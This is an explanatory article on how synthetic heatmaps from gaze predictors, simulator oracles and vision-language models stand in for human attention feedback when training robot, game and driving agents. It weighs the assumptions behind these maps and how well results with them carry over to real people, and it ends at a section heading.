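# Simulated human attention in agent training: how synthetic heatmaps replace human feedback, what they assume and how far the results carry over

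## What is being replaced, and why researchers simulate it

A heatmap, or saliency map, is a grid of weights over an image that marks how important each region is. Some methods for training robots, game-playing programs and driving systems use heatmaps as a teaching signal. As it learns what to do, the agent (the program being trained) also receives a map of where a person would look in the scene, or which parts a person would call important. Collecting these maps from people is slow, so researchers often write a program or use an existing model to produce them. They then need separate evidence to show that a result would hold with real people.

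In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) motivate their method, EXPAND, with the example of a driving agent that brakes at a junction. A human trainer tells the agent that braking was right and highlights the stop sign in the camera image as the reason. They point out that the highlighting requires no extra expertise, because someone who could not name the best steering angle can still judge whether braking was right and which object made it right.

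### What a heatmap adds to a verdict

An agent can learn to brake in several ways, one of which is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The agent observes the situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward, usually from a function that somebody wrote in advance. Its policy, here a neural network, maps what it observes to what it does, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

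Imitation learning does not use a reward. A person drives while the system records each image and the action the person took, and the policy learns to reproduce those actions. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, in which training reduces the average error between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Many robots learn this way, including those that run vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

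Evaluative feedback is the reaction of a person watching the agent, such as the "good" or "bad" of the driving case. It suits tasks that the person cannot perform, since people usually know good behaviour when they see it (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). One well-known way to use this feedback is TAMER, which *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) describes and extends. The agent fits a function H(s, a) that predicts the person's feedback, typically +1 or −1, for action a in situation s, and then always takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER assumes that the person has weighed the long-term consequences before reacting.

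A verdict of this kind gives one bit of information about an image with thousands of pixels. It doesn't show which pixels mattered, and sometimes that is what the agent gets wrong. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) retells an example in which the training images come from inside the cab and show a brake indicator on the dashboard, which is on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the indicator is on" therefore fits the recordings about as well as "brake when the traffic light is red", but an agent that has learned the indicator rule will not start braking on its own. More praise for the same braking does not help, because the praise is consistent with both rules. A heatmap with its weight on the traffic light and none on the dashboard distinguishes them.

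Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this failure causal confusion. It is closely related to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. A heatmap is only a partial remedy because it marks where the relevant information is, but not what that information is. If it highlights a traffic light, the agent still has to learn from rewards, demonstrations or verdicts whether the light's colour, shape or mere presence should trigger the brake.

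### Four things that all get called saliency

Papers in this area use "saliency" and "attention" for four different things, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Researchers record human gaze with an eye tracker. In *GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people operated a robot remotely while a tracker sampled where they looked on the robot's camera image 300 times a second. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator. An eye tracker records points, so researchers turn them into a heatmap by placing a soft round blob (a Gaussian) on each one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also add points from earlier and later frames, with blobs that get fainter and wider the further away they are in time. Researchers choose the blob width and the time window, so even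 heatmaps made from real gaze involve some modelling.

Attention data collected from people sometimes includes a large synthetic component. The robot in *GazeAct* has three cameras, but the operator sees only one view at a time, so Pani and colleagues calculate where the gaze point would fall in the other views. On five representative tasks, the calculation succeeded for 71.0% of the right-wrist camera targets and 79.4% of the left-wrist ones. Where it fails, the method substitutes a blob in the middle of the image that isn't based on the operator's gaze.

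Gaze directly shows only where the eyes pointed, but Zhang and colleagues infer more from it. Only the centre of the eye sees sharply, so people have to move their eyes to whatever they need at that moment, and the object they look at often reveals the goal of the action. But a person who operates a robot also needs to keep an eye on the robot. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compares gaze across the devices people use to demonstrate pick-and-place tasks, and distinguishes looking at the goal of the task from looking at the robot's hand to check on it. Policies that used gaze from the natural condition did best. The worst used gaze from a leader-follower device, where the person moves one arm and a second arm copies it. Gaze from conditions other than the natural one sometimes made a policy worse than using no gaze, so even real human gaze can be a poor training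 signal. The suggested explanation is that the robot already has data on where its hand is, so gaze at the hand adds little.

Human annotation is a region that a person deliberately marks as relevant. People draw boxes in *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for collecting human feedback, and click on pixels in *ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024). Annotation is evidence of what a person judges relevant when asked, which may differ from where they look. A driver may glance at the mirror out of habit without marking it, or mark a sign that she saw only from the corner of her eye. People rarely mark every frame. *Uni-RLHF* describes a model that learns from the boxes and then produces maps for other images, so the "human annotation" an agent receives may be a model's extrapolation from what people marked.

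A synthetic heatmap is made by a program or model that imitates where a person would look or what a person would mark, and no one needs to have looked at the frame itself. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, run a gaze predictor over robot videos. The predictor is a model that learned from recorded gaze and outputs a heatmap for a new image. Such a heatmap is evidence of where other people looked in other scenes, and using it assumes that the pattern carries over to the new image.

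Other synthetic maps come from an oracle, a program that gives feedback in a person's place and usually has information the agent lacks, such as the exact position of every object in a simulator. In *Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* (2026), the training program picks points on the surfaces of simulated obstacles, shifts each by up to 5 pixels and blurs them. The resulting maps reflect where the obstacles are and the designers' view that people look at obstacles. During training, they stand in for the output of GazeLNN, the gaze predictor that the robot uses once training is over. Because GazeLNN itself imitates people, the maps imitate human attention only indirectly.

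The agent's own attention map comes out of its network, and no person takes part. In the VLA policy that Pani and Yang train, the network divides each camera image into patches, for instance a 16 × 16 grid. It computes a vector for every patch (the keys, K) and one vector for the written instruction (the query, Q), and the map is

S = softmax(QKᵀ / √d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A patch whose key matches the instruction well gets a large weight. For a convolutional network, Banayeeanzade and colleagues use the strength of activation in the last convolutional layer instead. Either way the map is evidence about one layer of the network. It is fairly weak evidence even about the agent's actions, because later layers may make little use of a patch that this layer weights heavily.

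The agent's attention map is especially easy to confuse with a human one because so many methods train the two to match. These methods add an attention loss, a penalty for the difference between the agent's map and a target heatmap, and multiply it by a guidance weight, λ, which sets how strongly the penalty counts against the main training objective. A resemblance between the agent's map and the target is therefore the intended result of the penalty. Pani and Yang present images of the trained policy's attention as mirroring human strategies. The images confirm that the optimisation worked, but they are not independent evidence that the policy has learned anything else from people.

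### Why researchers simulate the human

One reason to simulate human attention is that recording it is expensive and laborious. Zhang and colleagues name eye-tracking hardware and software as a concern, although trackers have become more accurate and more portable. In *GazeAct*, each participant performed 15 demonstrations of each of 40 tasks, for a total of 12,000 demonstrations. At about 30 seconds each, that is roughly 100 hours of recorded operation, not counting the time needed to calibrate the tracker and reset the scene.

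Those hours provide gaze only for newly collected data. Large existing robot datasets, such as DROID with 76,000 demonstrations and RT-1 with 130,000, contain no gaze, and it can't be recorded from the original operators after the fact. Researchers can track people's eyes while they watch a replay, as Pani and colleagues did for one simulated benchmark, but someone watching may not look where the operator did. A gaze predictor can run on the old video, which is Pani and Yang's main practical argument for using one.

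In reinforcement learning, a person would have to review even more images, because the agent keeps generating new ones for as long as it trains. Karalus and Lindner put the requirement for leading systems at millions of episodes and billions of frames, which is more than any trainer would watch.

Experiments also need repeating, because training depends on random starting conditions and a single run shows little. Researchers want to rerun everything whenever they change a setting, too. Testing five methods on five tasks with five random starts takes 125 runs. If each run takes half an hour of a trainer's time, one version of the experiment takes more than 60 hours. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) note in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* that people who come back for every run get to know how the agent behaves, which biases the later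 runs. Karalus and Lindner argue that when only a handful of people take part, chance differences between them can be mistaken for differences between methods.

Researchers also simulate feedback to compare methods fairly. If a generous trainer teaches one agent and a strict trainer teaches another, the results partly reflect the difference between the trainers. Guan and colleagues chose a synthetic oracle for their main experiments because it gives consistent feedback across runs. In imitation learning on a fixed dataset, every method can receive the same maps for the same images. In reinforcement learning, the agents encounter different situations, so only the rule that generates the feedback stays the same.

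An oracle also lets experimenters control the error rate of the feedback, which they mostly can't do with people. Karalus and Lindner can set how often their oracle responds and how often it responds at random, so they can see how a method degrades as the feedback gets worse. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly varies the accuracy, availability and knowledge of its simulated users.

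### A convenience or a replacement

These are good reasons, but they serve two kinds of project that need quite different evidence. In the first, an oracle provides the signal while the method is being developed, and people will provide it later. Karalus and Lindner, for example, want novices to be able to train service robots, but they test with an oracle because collecting feedback from novices is costly. In the second, the synthetic map permanently replaces human feedback as part of the training method.

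If researchers use a simulated oracle for convenience, its results are a prediction about training with people, and they need evidence that the results carry over. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that results with simulated oracles can differ from results with human users, and calls for more work on what makes the two kinds of feedback different. Zhang and colleagues describe part of the reason. Some trainers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, others mainly punish, and some hardly respond, yet whether a learning algorithm converges depends critically on whether it gets the type of feedback it assumes. An oracle built to fit the algorithm always gives that type. These findings concern judgments of actions as good or bad, not heatmaps, but heatmaps are probably no easier to simulate, because people can disagree about regions of an image in many more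 ways than about a choice between two buttons.

A permanent replacement is much easier to justify, because it only has to improve the agent. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must find an object by its location, Pani and Yang report 95.5% success with the predicted maps and 85.9% without. Someone building a robot can use that result whether or not the maps resemble anybody's gaze. However, an extra penalty might help wherever the map puts its weight. To credit the content of the maps with the gain, the builder would also want to try a control map, a deliberately uninformative or wrong heatmap such as a uniform one.

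A simulated replacement for human feedback needs stronger evidence when it is presented as human guidance than when it is used only for convenience. Pani and Yang call their maps synthetic when they explain how they made them, and they checked the predictor against the recorded gaze of people watching simulation videos. But they also conclude that human perceptual priors can significantly accelerate robot learning, which is a claim about people, and they leave training on real eye-tracking data to future work.

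*GazeAct*, which shares both authors with the earlier paper, later collected real human gaze. On six real-robot tasks, the average success rate was 59.5% without any maps, 67.2% with maps from an off-the-shelf predictor and 73.5% with recorded gaze. The predictor did well as a replacement here, adding almost 8 points without the need to buy an eye tracker. But that was only a little over half of the improvement from recorded gaze, so the predictor's result would have underestimated how much real gaze helps.

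## Generating a synthetic heatmap

Methods for making synthetic heatmaps differ in how much recorded human attention they use. A simulator can generate a map from the positions of its objects without any human data. A predictor can learn from a few human-annotated frames or from hours of recorded gaze. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can name relevant objects because it was trained on huge collections of images and text, even if it has no record of where anyone looked.

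Most of these methods choose points in the image and spread each one into a blob. The width of the blob is a separate decision, and it can change the map as much as the choice of points does.

### How wide to make the blob

The usual blob is a Gaussian, in which a cell at distance d from the chosen point gets the weight

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where σ is the width. Take an image of 3 × 3 cells, with the chosen point in the middle cell and a width of one cell. The centre gets exp(0) = 1. The four edge cells lie at distance 1 and get exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 each, and the four corners, at distance √2, get exp(−1) ≈ 0.368 each. These nine weights add up to about 4.898. Normalizing the map means dividing each weight by that total, which leaves about 0.204 for the centre, 0.124 for each edge cell and 0.075 for each corner. So the chosen cell ends up with only a fifth of the weight.

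Other widths give very different maps for the same point:

| Width (cells) | Centre | Each edge cell | Each corner | Centre ÷ corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.619 | 0.084 | 0.011 | 55 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.124 | 0.075 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.102 | 1.3 |

Suppose a robot has to grasp a cup in the centre cell. The cup's handle extends into an edge cell, and an irrelevant bottle stands in a corner cell. At a width of half a cell, the cup gets 55 times as much weight as the bottle, but the handle gets only 0.084, less than the 0.111 each cell would get in a uniform map. A width of one cell raises the handle's weight above 0.111. At two cells, the bottle gets 0.102, not much less than the cup, so a policy would learn little from the map about which object matters.

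When the weights are normalized to sum to 1, a second relevant object reduces the weight on the first. Some methods instead scale the map so that its highest value is 1, and two objects that are far apart can then both have full weight.

### Simulator state

An oracle can read object positions from the simulator, so the designer only has to decide which objects matter, as in EXPAND's hand-coded highlights for video games. Each map takes almost no effort to generate, so the method suits reinforcement learning.

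*Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation* uses synthetic heatmaps to train a drone to turn its camera, which moves independently of its body, towards things that would attract a person's eye. The simulator represents each obstacle as a mesh of small flat faces. The training program samples points from these faces, then shifts and blurs them to make the heatmap. The policy receives the heatmap and a depth image, and part of its reward depends on keeping the marked regions near the centre of the camera's view.

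A real room has no list of meshes to look up, so GazeLNN generates the heatmaps in flight. It was trained on OSIE, a set of 700 images with eye-tracking data from 15 people who each viewed all of them. For each new image, GazeLNN predicts a sequence of eight fixations (places where the eye would pause), which the system merges into one heatmap.

The policy therefore flies with a different kind of heatmap from the one it trained on. In training, a bright region always meant an obstacle. In flight, the predictor also drew the camera towards posters and the corners of the room, and it might give very little weight to a plain grey pillar. A policy that had learned to treat bright regions as obstacles would avoid the poster and could hit the pillar. This drone may not depend on the heatmap to avoid collisions, because it also has a depth image and a local map of occupied space, but a policy without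 them might. The predictor also starts every sequence of fixations at the centre of the image, whereas the training maps put weight wherever the obstacles are.

The random shifts prepare the policy for a predictor that marks the right object slightly off target, but not for one that marks different objects.

The test flights can't show how much the mismatch hurts performance, because the designers compared the moving camera only with a camera fixed facing forward. The moving camera mapped 55,524 small cubes of space and the fixed one 37,067. Of the cubes that GazeLNN marked as salient, the moving camera mapped 6,770 and the fixed one 873. A camera that turns will usually cover more of a room than a fixed one, even with a poor heatmap. Comparing the simulator's heatmaps with the predictor's output on the same scenes would be more informative, though it would need realistic colour images from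 the simulator.

### A predictor trained on a few annotated frames

In 2024, Liang and colleagues tried to apply human judgment to every frame by having a person annotate only a few. The annotator clicks on the parts of an image that matter for the task, and the interface places a Gaussian with a width of 10 pixels on each click, in an image 256 pixels wide. They annotated 10 random frames for each of four tasks with a real robot arm. They then trained PiCANet, an existing saliency network, on those frames and used it to label the rest. To keep the network from memorising such a small set, they also trained it on flipped and recoloured copies.

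Someone has to spend a few minutes clicking for every new task, because Liang and colleagues train a new predictor each time. They did this because the ready-made version of PiCANet performed badly. It had learned from 10,553 ordinary images to pick out the most prominent object, which in robot scenes was the arm. It missed the drawer handle and the goal location, which the robot needs to find. Prominence in a photograph is a poor substitute for relevance to a task, although gaze predictors can do better, as the off-the-shelf one in *GazeAct* did.

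How many annotations are enough is less clear. Going from 5 annotated frames to 30 cut the predictor's mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel from the human map, from 0.0086 to 0.0020. However, even a poor prediction can have a low error because most of each map is empty. If a click has a peak weight of 1, its blob adds up to about 2π × 10² ≈ 628, spread over 65,536 pixels, so a blank prediction for an image with one click would have an error of only about 0.0096. The F-score is more useful here because it would be zero for a blank map. It combines how much of the marked region the predictor finds with how much of what it marks is correct, and it stayed at about 0.80 throughout, so by that measure the additional 25 frames made almost no difference.

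With the maps, average success in four simulated manipulation tasks rose from 48% to 65% when the image encoder was a transformer and from 46% to 58% when it was a convolutional network. On the real arm, the robot completed 27 of 40 attempts with the maps and 14 of 40 without them. These policies take the predicted map as an input even after training, so the predictor has to keep running on the robot. Liang and colleagues removed two of its layers to cut the time per frame from 0.1 to 0.01 seconds.

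With so few annotations, one annotation error can affect many frames. If someone marks the apple but forgets the bowl it should go into, the predictor will probably leave the bowl out of every frame it labels. The predictor also labels each frame separately. Liang and colleagues expect longer tasks with several objects to need annotated video, since the relevant object changes between steps, but they acknowledge that clicking through video could be tedious.

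### A predictor trained on recorded gaze

Eye tracking produces far more data per hour than clicking. *AEGIS* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 20 people driving in the CARLA simulator with a virtual-reality headset, a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove six scenarios of about five minutes, such as following a car that might brake abruptly or turning left across oncoming traffic. The recordings total 600 minutes of driving and 1.2 million frames. The researchers wanted longer and more varied drives, but the headset made some people motion sick.

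To make the target map for a frame, Zhuang and colleagues take the gaze positions from the previous ten frames and blur them with a Gaussian one degree of visual angle wide. They chose that width to match the eye's area of sharpest vision. The headset's own tracking error is between 0.5 and 1.1 degrees, so a much narrower blur would imply more precision than the tracker has. They then train a small convolutional network to predict these maps from segmentation images, in which each pixel shows only the type of object it belongs to. The network takes 0.005 seconds per image, fast enough to guide an agent throughout reinforcement learning.

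Drivers spend much of their time looking straight ahead, so any gaze predictor for driving needs to beat a fixed blob in the middle of the image. This one does so easily on most measures. Its maps have a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded ones, against 0.16 for the blob. But the two are nearly equal on normalized scanpath saliency, at 0.54 for the predictor and 0.52 for the blob. This score is the height of the map at the points where people looked, in standard deviations above the map's average. The predictor therefore matches the overall shape of the human maps much better, but it may be little better at putting its peaks where people looked.

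In *AEGIS*, the predictor works on images close to its training data, because people and agents drove in the same simulator. The main difference comes from the test towns, where the agents had not trained. In the left-turn scenario, agents with and without the heatmaps both succeeded 71% of the time in the training town. In a new town, the guided agents dropped to 65% and the unguided ones to 33%. When following a car in a new town, guided agents succeeded 62% of the time and unguided ones 18%, but the guided agents' results had a spread of ±48 percentage points across only five training runs, so the left-turn result is more convincing. It also fits the idea that the maps keep an agent from relying on scenery that happens to be useful in one town.

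A less obvious change is that an agent early in training gets into situations a licensed driver rarely would, such as stopping in the middle of a junction for no reason. The predictor's training data includes little gaze from such situations, so its maps there are mostly extrapolation.

One failure that Zhuang and colleagues describe may come from copying human attention too closely. On a bend, the agent kept its attention on the curve ahead and hit the car in front. The researchers suggest that it may have been anticipating oncoming traffic. A human driver might look at the same place but could still notice the car in front with peripheral vision. This explanation is a guess based on a single visualisation.

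For their vision-language-action policies, Pani and Yang apply a predictor to footage that differs much more from its training data. The predictor, GLC (Global–Local Correlation), learned from recorded gaze in real-world egocentric video, which comes from a camera worn by the person doing the task. GLC takes a short clip of a robot recording and produces a heatmap for each frame. The program then smooths the maps with a weighted average over neighbouring frames, giving the current frame the most weight, and adds up the values within each patch of the policy's image grid. It replaces any completely empty heatmap with a uniform one.

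This average includes frames from after the moment in question. GLC doesn't receive the written instruction, and two tasks can start from nearly identical scenes, so a still image often can't show which object the robot will need. The later frames help because they show where the arm goes. A robot choosing its next movement doesn't have them, but the policy needs the maps only during training, when the whole recorded demonstration is available.

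Moving the predictor appears to have worked. Average success across four sets of simulated tasks rose from 82.0% to 90.8%, and improvements on three physical-robot tasks ranged from 8 to 12 percentage points. With OpenVLA, a different policy architecture, the average across the four simulated sets rose from 68.5% to 74.2%.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Two of the ten tasks in LIBERO-Spatial account for about 8 of the 9.6 points gained there. Success at picking up a bowl next to a plate rose from 50% to 100%, and success with a bowl on a wooden cabinet rose from 70.3% to 100%. Several tasks were already at 100% and could not improve. Success fell on two tasks, from 80% to 73.3% for taking a bowl from a cabinet drawer and from 100% to 91.3% for taking one from a cookie box. In one failure that Pani and Yang visualise, the policy's attention is on the cabinet handle instead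 of the bowl. People in household videos probably look at a handle because they are about to pull it, so the policy's focus on the handle could come from GLC's training data.

The benefit of synthetic heatmaps depends on the gaze predictor. When Pani and Yang replaced GLC with DeepGaze, which works on single frames, success on LIBERO-Spatial was 86.3%, almost the same as the 85.9% without any maps. They take this as evidence that the accuracy of the predicted gaze matters. GLC uses video and was also trained on different data, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

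One way to reduce the gap between household video and simulated robots is to record gaze on the robot scenes themselves. Pani and Yang told participants what each task was and tracked their eyes as they watched simulation videos. The overlap with the predicted maps was fairly high. Of the 32 regions with the most gaze in each map, about 26 matched, and these shared regions made up 68.6% of all the regions that either map selected. Pani and Yang also fine-tuned GLC on the recordings and trained a policy with the resulting maps. Its success rate on LIBERO-Spatial was 94.8%, compared with 95.5% when GLC was not fine-tuned.

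The additional human data brought no overall benefit on this benchmark. It may have helped with the drawer task, where success rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, but the policy without heatmaps still did slightly better. Many tasks were already at 100%, so any improvement would be hard to detect. The participants also watched the robot rather than operating it.

### A vision-language model

Gaze and saliency predictors output weights without identifying the objects those weights fall on. Another approach finds the objects first and then decides which ones matter. *Uni-RLHF* offers one version, in which a detector outlines every object in a game scene and a person deselects the irrelevant ones. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a VLM instead of a person to decide which objects matter.

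A year earlier, Liang and colleagues had reported that even the best VLMs failed to identify the task-relevant regions of their robot images. Models have improved since then, but Gong and colleagues also give their VLM an easier task. It chooses from a list of objects, and a separate detector locates the objects.

The VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, first receives 25 frames spaced evenly through a demonstration. It uses them to summarize the task, the surroundings and possible dangers, and to list the objects that might appear. It has to infer the task because the recordings come without descriptions. The task determines which objects matter. For example, a carrot matters if the robot is picking it up, but not if the robot is slicing a tomato in the same scene.

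The detector Grounding DINO then looks for the listed objects in every frame, and a matching algorithm links each object's boxes from one frame to the next. The program cuts the recording into stretches during which the set of visible objects stays the same. For the first frame of each stretch, the VLM receives the image, the summary, the objects with their boxes and the expert's action. It selects the objects important for that action, and the program drops the others for the whole stretch. If the VLM flags an important object as missing from the list, the detector searches again. Querying the VLM once per stretch takes much less compute than querying it for every frame, but it still means running a very large model over the whole dataset.

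The last step turns the selected objects into a heatmap. Each object gets a Gaussian at its centre, along with fainter and wider ones at its positions in the four previous frames:

g(p) = Σₖ αᵏ Σᵢ exp(−‖p − μᵢₖ‖² / 2(γ/βᵏ)²).

Here p is a pixel, μᵢₖ is the centre of object i as it was k frames ago, and k runs from 0 to 4. With α = 0.7, β = 0.8 and a starting width γ of 15 pixels for driving, the oldest blob is about a quarter as high as the newest and almost 37 pixels wide. Finally, the program scales the map to between 0 and 1.

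The history makes the blobs wider even when nothing moves. For a stationary object, a single Gaussian of width 15 gives a pixel 30 pixels from the centre a weight of 0.14, relative to a peak of 1. Adding the four older blobs raises that weight to 0.33. Gong and colleagues found that adding this history to maps made frame by frame raised the average driving score from 28.3 to 41.0. They point out that the history makes up for moments when the detector misses an object. But it also widens the blobs, so some of the improvement could come from the width alone. A comparison with a wider single-frame blob would help separate the two effects.

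For the robot arm, Gong and colleagues set γ to 30 pixels. That is 4.7% of the width of the original camera image, the same proportion as in the driving experiments, but 11.7% of the width of the 256-pixel image that the policy receives after cropping and shrinking. Reproducing a heatmap therefore requires knowing both the width of the blobs in pixels and the resolution at which the program drew them.

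In CARLA, plain behavioural cloning scored 47.8 on routes from the training data and 12.2 on new ones, while cloning with the VLM's maps scored 62.4 and 30.2. The demonstrations included recorded human gaze, so Gong and colleagues also compared their method with several that use it. Theirs beat the best of these by about 2 points on both sets of routes, but the standard errors of its scores are 3.9 and 2.8 points, so it's safer to say that the VLM's maps did about as well as recorded gaze. On the robot arm, the policy with heatmaps succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts and plain cloning in 8. The gap was widest with irrelevant objects in the background, where plain cloning succeeded in 1 of 20 attempts.

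The most worrying failure comes from judging importance only once per stretch. If a pedestrian is on the pavement when a stretch begins, the VLM can reasonably rate them as unimportant, and the program removes them from the map. If the pedestrian then steps into the road, the set of visible objects stays the same, so no new stretch begins and the VLM isn't queried again. The heatmap still omits the pedestrian when the driver most needs to react. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that current VLMs have limited ability to perceive motion. A builder could also query the VLM at fixed intervals, or whenever the expert's action changes sharply, but this would take more computing.

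The maps also depend on the detector, which must locate the objects the VLM chooses. Grounding DINO could not find the robot's gripper, so Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a second detector to locate it. Fine-tuning a detector normally requires images in which someone has marked the object, so although the method avoids collecting human attention data, it may still need some manual labelling for an unusual robot.

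## What a synthetic heatmap assumes about human attention

Anyone who replaces a person with a program makes several assumptions about how people attend to a scene. These assumptions are easy to leave unstated, but experiments could refute each of them. A false assumption matters most when real people will later replace the program, because a synthetic map that stays in use permanently only has to improve the agent.

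### People look at what matters for the decision

Every method that uses recorded gaze or a gaze predictor depends on this claim. The drone in *Fast Human Attention Prediction for Fixation-guided Active Perception in Autonomous Navigation*, for example, uses a predictor to turn its camera towards the places where a person would probably look.

*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared the attention of expert players and trained agents in six Atari games. The agents learned only from the images and the score. To map an agent's attention, Guo and colleagues blurred one small area of a frame at a time and measured how much the network's internal output changed. The frames came from the agents' own games and had no recorded human gaze, so the human maps came from a gaze predictor trained on *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a dataset of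 people's gaze and actions in Atari games. On test frames from that dataset, the predictor's maps had a correlation of 0.56 with recorded gaze.

The correlation between the agents' maps and the human ones was 0.17 before training and 0.32 after it. This similarity also correlated with the game score, at 0.81 on average. Both rise during training, so this doesn't show that human-like attention makes an agent play better. But Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison with a map of whatever was moving and a map of whatever stood out by colour, orientation or brightness, and the correlations with the score were only 0.40 and −0.26. So the agents were learning to attend to something more specific than movement or bright colours, and the experts' gaze partly matched it. That is decent evidence that experts look at things that affect the score, although 0.32 is a modest correlation.

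People also look at what matters when they walk around. *Comparing Utility of Inertial, Occupancy, Semantic, and Intent Information in Human Motion* (2026) describes models that predict how a person will move during daily tasks. Adding the person's gaze gave a 29% lower error in predicting when they would slow down. Gaze helped less when the model already had data on which parts of the space were occupied, so part of its value was in showing where things were. An agent with a depth camera may therefore gain less from gaze than one with only colour images.

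The claim is weaker for people who have no task. Zhang and colleagues point out that traditional saliency research records people looking freely at pictures or videos, and a predictor that learns from such data can only learn what catches the eye. They also note that gaze in egocentric video is heavily biased towards the centre of the image. People turn their heads towards what they look at, but a camera fixed above a table doesn't turn, so a predictor that has learned to favour the centre could put weight on an empty patch of table.

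Even if people look at everything relevant, they may also attend to irrelevant things. Castanheira and colleagues, in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, tested this with mazes. Participants moved a dot to a goal around six or seven obstacles, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on a nine-point scale. An existing model of planning, value-guided construal, predicted which obstacles participants needed to think about. It selects the set of obstacles that gives the best plan while keeping that set as small as possible.

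People tended to attend to irrelevant obstacles that were next to relevant ones. In the first dataset, with 161 people, awareness of an obstacle rose with awareness of the two nearest obstacles (regression coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with awareness of the two furthest (−0.13 each). The effect remained after Castanheira and colleagues controlled for the model's predictions of relevance, and it disappeared when they shuffled which obstacles counted as neighbours. They found the same pattern in a second online dataset of 162 people and in a new laboratory experiment with 35.

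A peer reviewer asked Castanheira and colleagues why a report of awareness should count as a measure of attention. They replied that they had followed earlier work with the same task, and the revised paper also compares awareness with other measures. Across separate groups of participants, awareness of an obstacle correlated at 0.86 with how accurately people remembered it and at 0.76 with how likely they were to reveal it by moving the mouse over it. The reviewer also suggested that attention might spread along the route as people trace it in their heads. Castanheira and colleagues answered that participants often noticed obstacles far from the route, but could not rule the idea out.

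An oracle that highlights only the relevant obstacles probably gives cleaner maps than people would, so an agent trained on its maps never has to cope with highlights on irrelevant obstacles nearby. The experiment doesn't show how large this problem is, because participants rated their awareness and weren't asked to mark which obstacles were relevant. If they had been, they might have left the nearby irrelevant ones out.

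### What people do not look at does not matter

This claim is much harder to defend. Methods that use the heatmap to hide or scramble the rest of the image depend on it most. A map with zeros outside the highlighted objects also depends on it if training penalises the agent for attending to the areas marked zero.

The main problem is covert attention, which means attending to something without looking directly at it. In the laboratory version of the maze experiment, participants had six seconds to plan a route while keeping their eyes on the centre of the screen. An eye tracker confirmed that they did so in most trials. They were still much more aware of some obstacles than others, and the results held when Castanheira and colleagues excluded trials with too much eye movement. A gaze heatmap from this experiment would have shown a blob in the middle of the screen and none of the obstacles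 that people were planning around.

Memory causes a similar problem. Guo and colleagues report that players rarely look at things that matter only in the long run, such as the number of lives left in Breakout or the oxygen bar in Seaquest. A player can check the oxygen and remember roughly how much is left, but an agent that sees only the last few frames has to read the bar every time.

Guo and colleagues could make their agents attend to items that matter in the long term by changing the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its value, and at 0.9999 it counts for more than 99%. In Breakout, agents with the lower setting attended mainly to the ball, while agents with the higher setting focused on the number of lives. The short-sighted agents resembled people most and also got the best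 average scores across the games. So a heatmap that leaves out long-term items may do no harm in these games and could even help. It would be riskier in a task where neglecting a gauge eventually causes a disaster.

*Seeing with Humans* (2016), which uses gaze to help a program write image captions, provides a simpler counterexample. In one of its photographs, a bench was important to the meaning of the scene but did not attract people's eyes.

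Guo and colleagues conclude that being looked at is enough to make a feature important but isn't necessary. They recommend a training loss that penalises an agent for missing what people look at and leaves it free to attend to other things as well. Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, use a loss intended to do this:

L = Σ g log(g / f),

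where g is the human weight on a cell of the image, f is the agent's weight on it and the sum runs over all cells. (The full version adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A cell with no human gaze has g = 0 and adds nothing to the loss, so it looks as if the agent can attend there for free.

Attending to objects that the human ignores raises the agent's loss, because the agent's weights have to sum to 1. Suppose all the human weight is on the ball. An agent that also puts all its weight there has a loss of log 1 = 0. If it divides its attention equally between the ball and the number of lives, its weight on the ball drops to a half and the loss rises to log 2 ≈ 0.69, even though the number of lives doesn't appear in the formula. With four equally weighted objects, including the ball, the loss is log 4 ≈ 1.39. A builder could instead scale the agent's map so that its highest value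 is 1, which would let several objects have full weight without raising the loss. But an agent could then reduce the loss to zero by attending equally to everything, so some penalty for attending elsewhere is hard to avoid.

A safer option is to keep the whole image available. The policy network in *Atari-HEAD* has two branches, one for the full frame and one for the frame multiplied by the predicted gaze map, and it averages their outputs. Parts of the image the player never looked at can still reach the policy through the first branch. The average game score was 115% higher than with ordinary imitation learning, but Saran and colleagues attribute much of the improvement from this design to the second branch's additional parameters and to having gaze maps available during play.

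### Gaze and deliberate annotation mark the same regions

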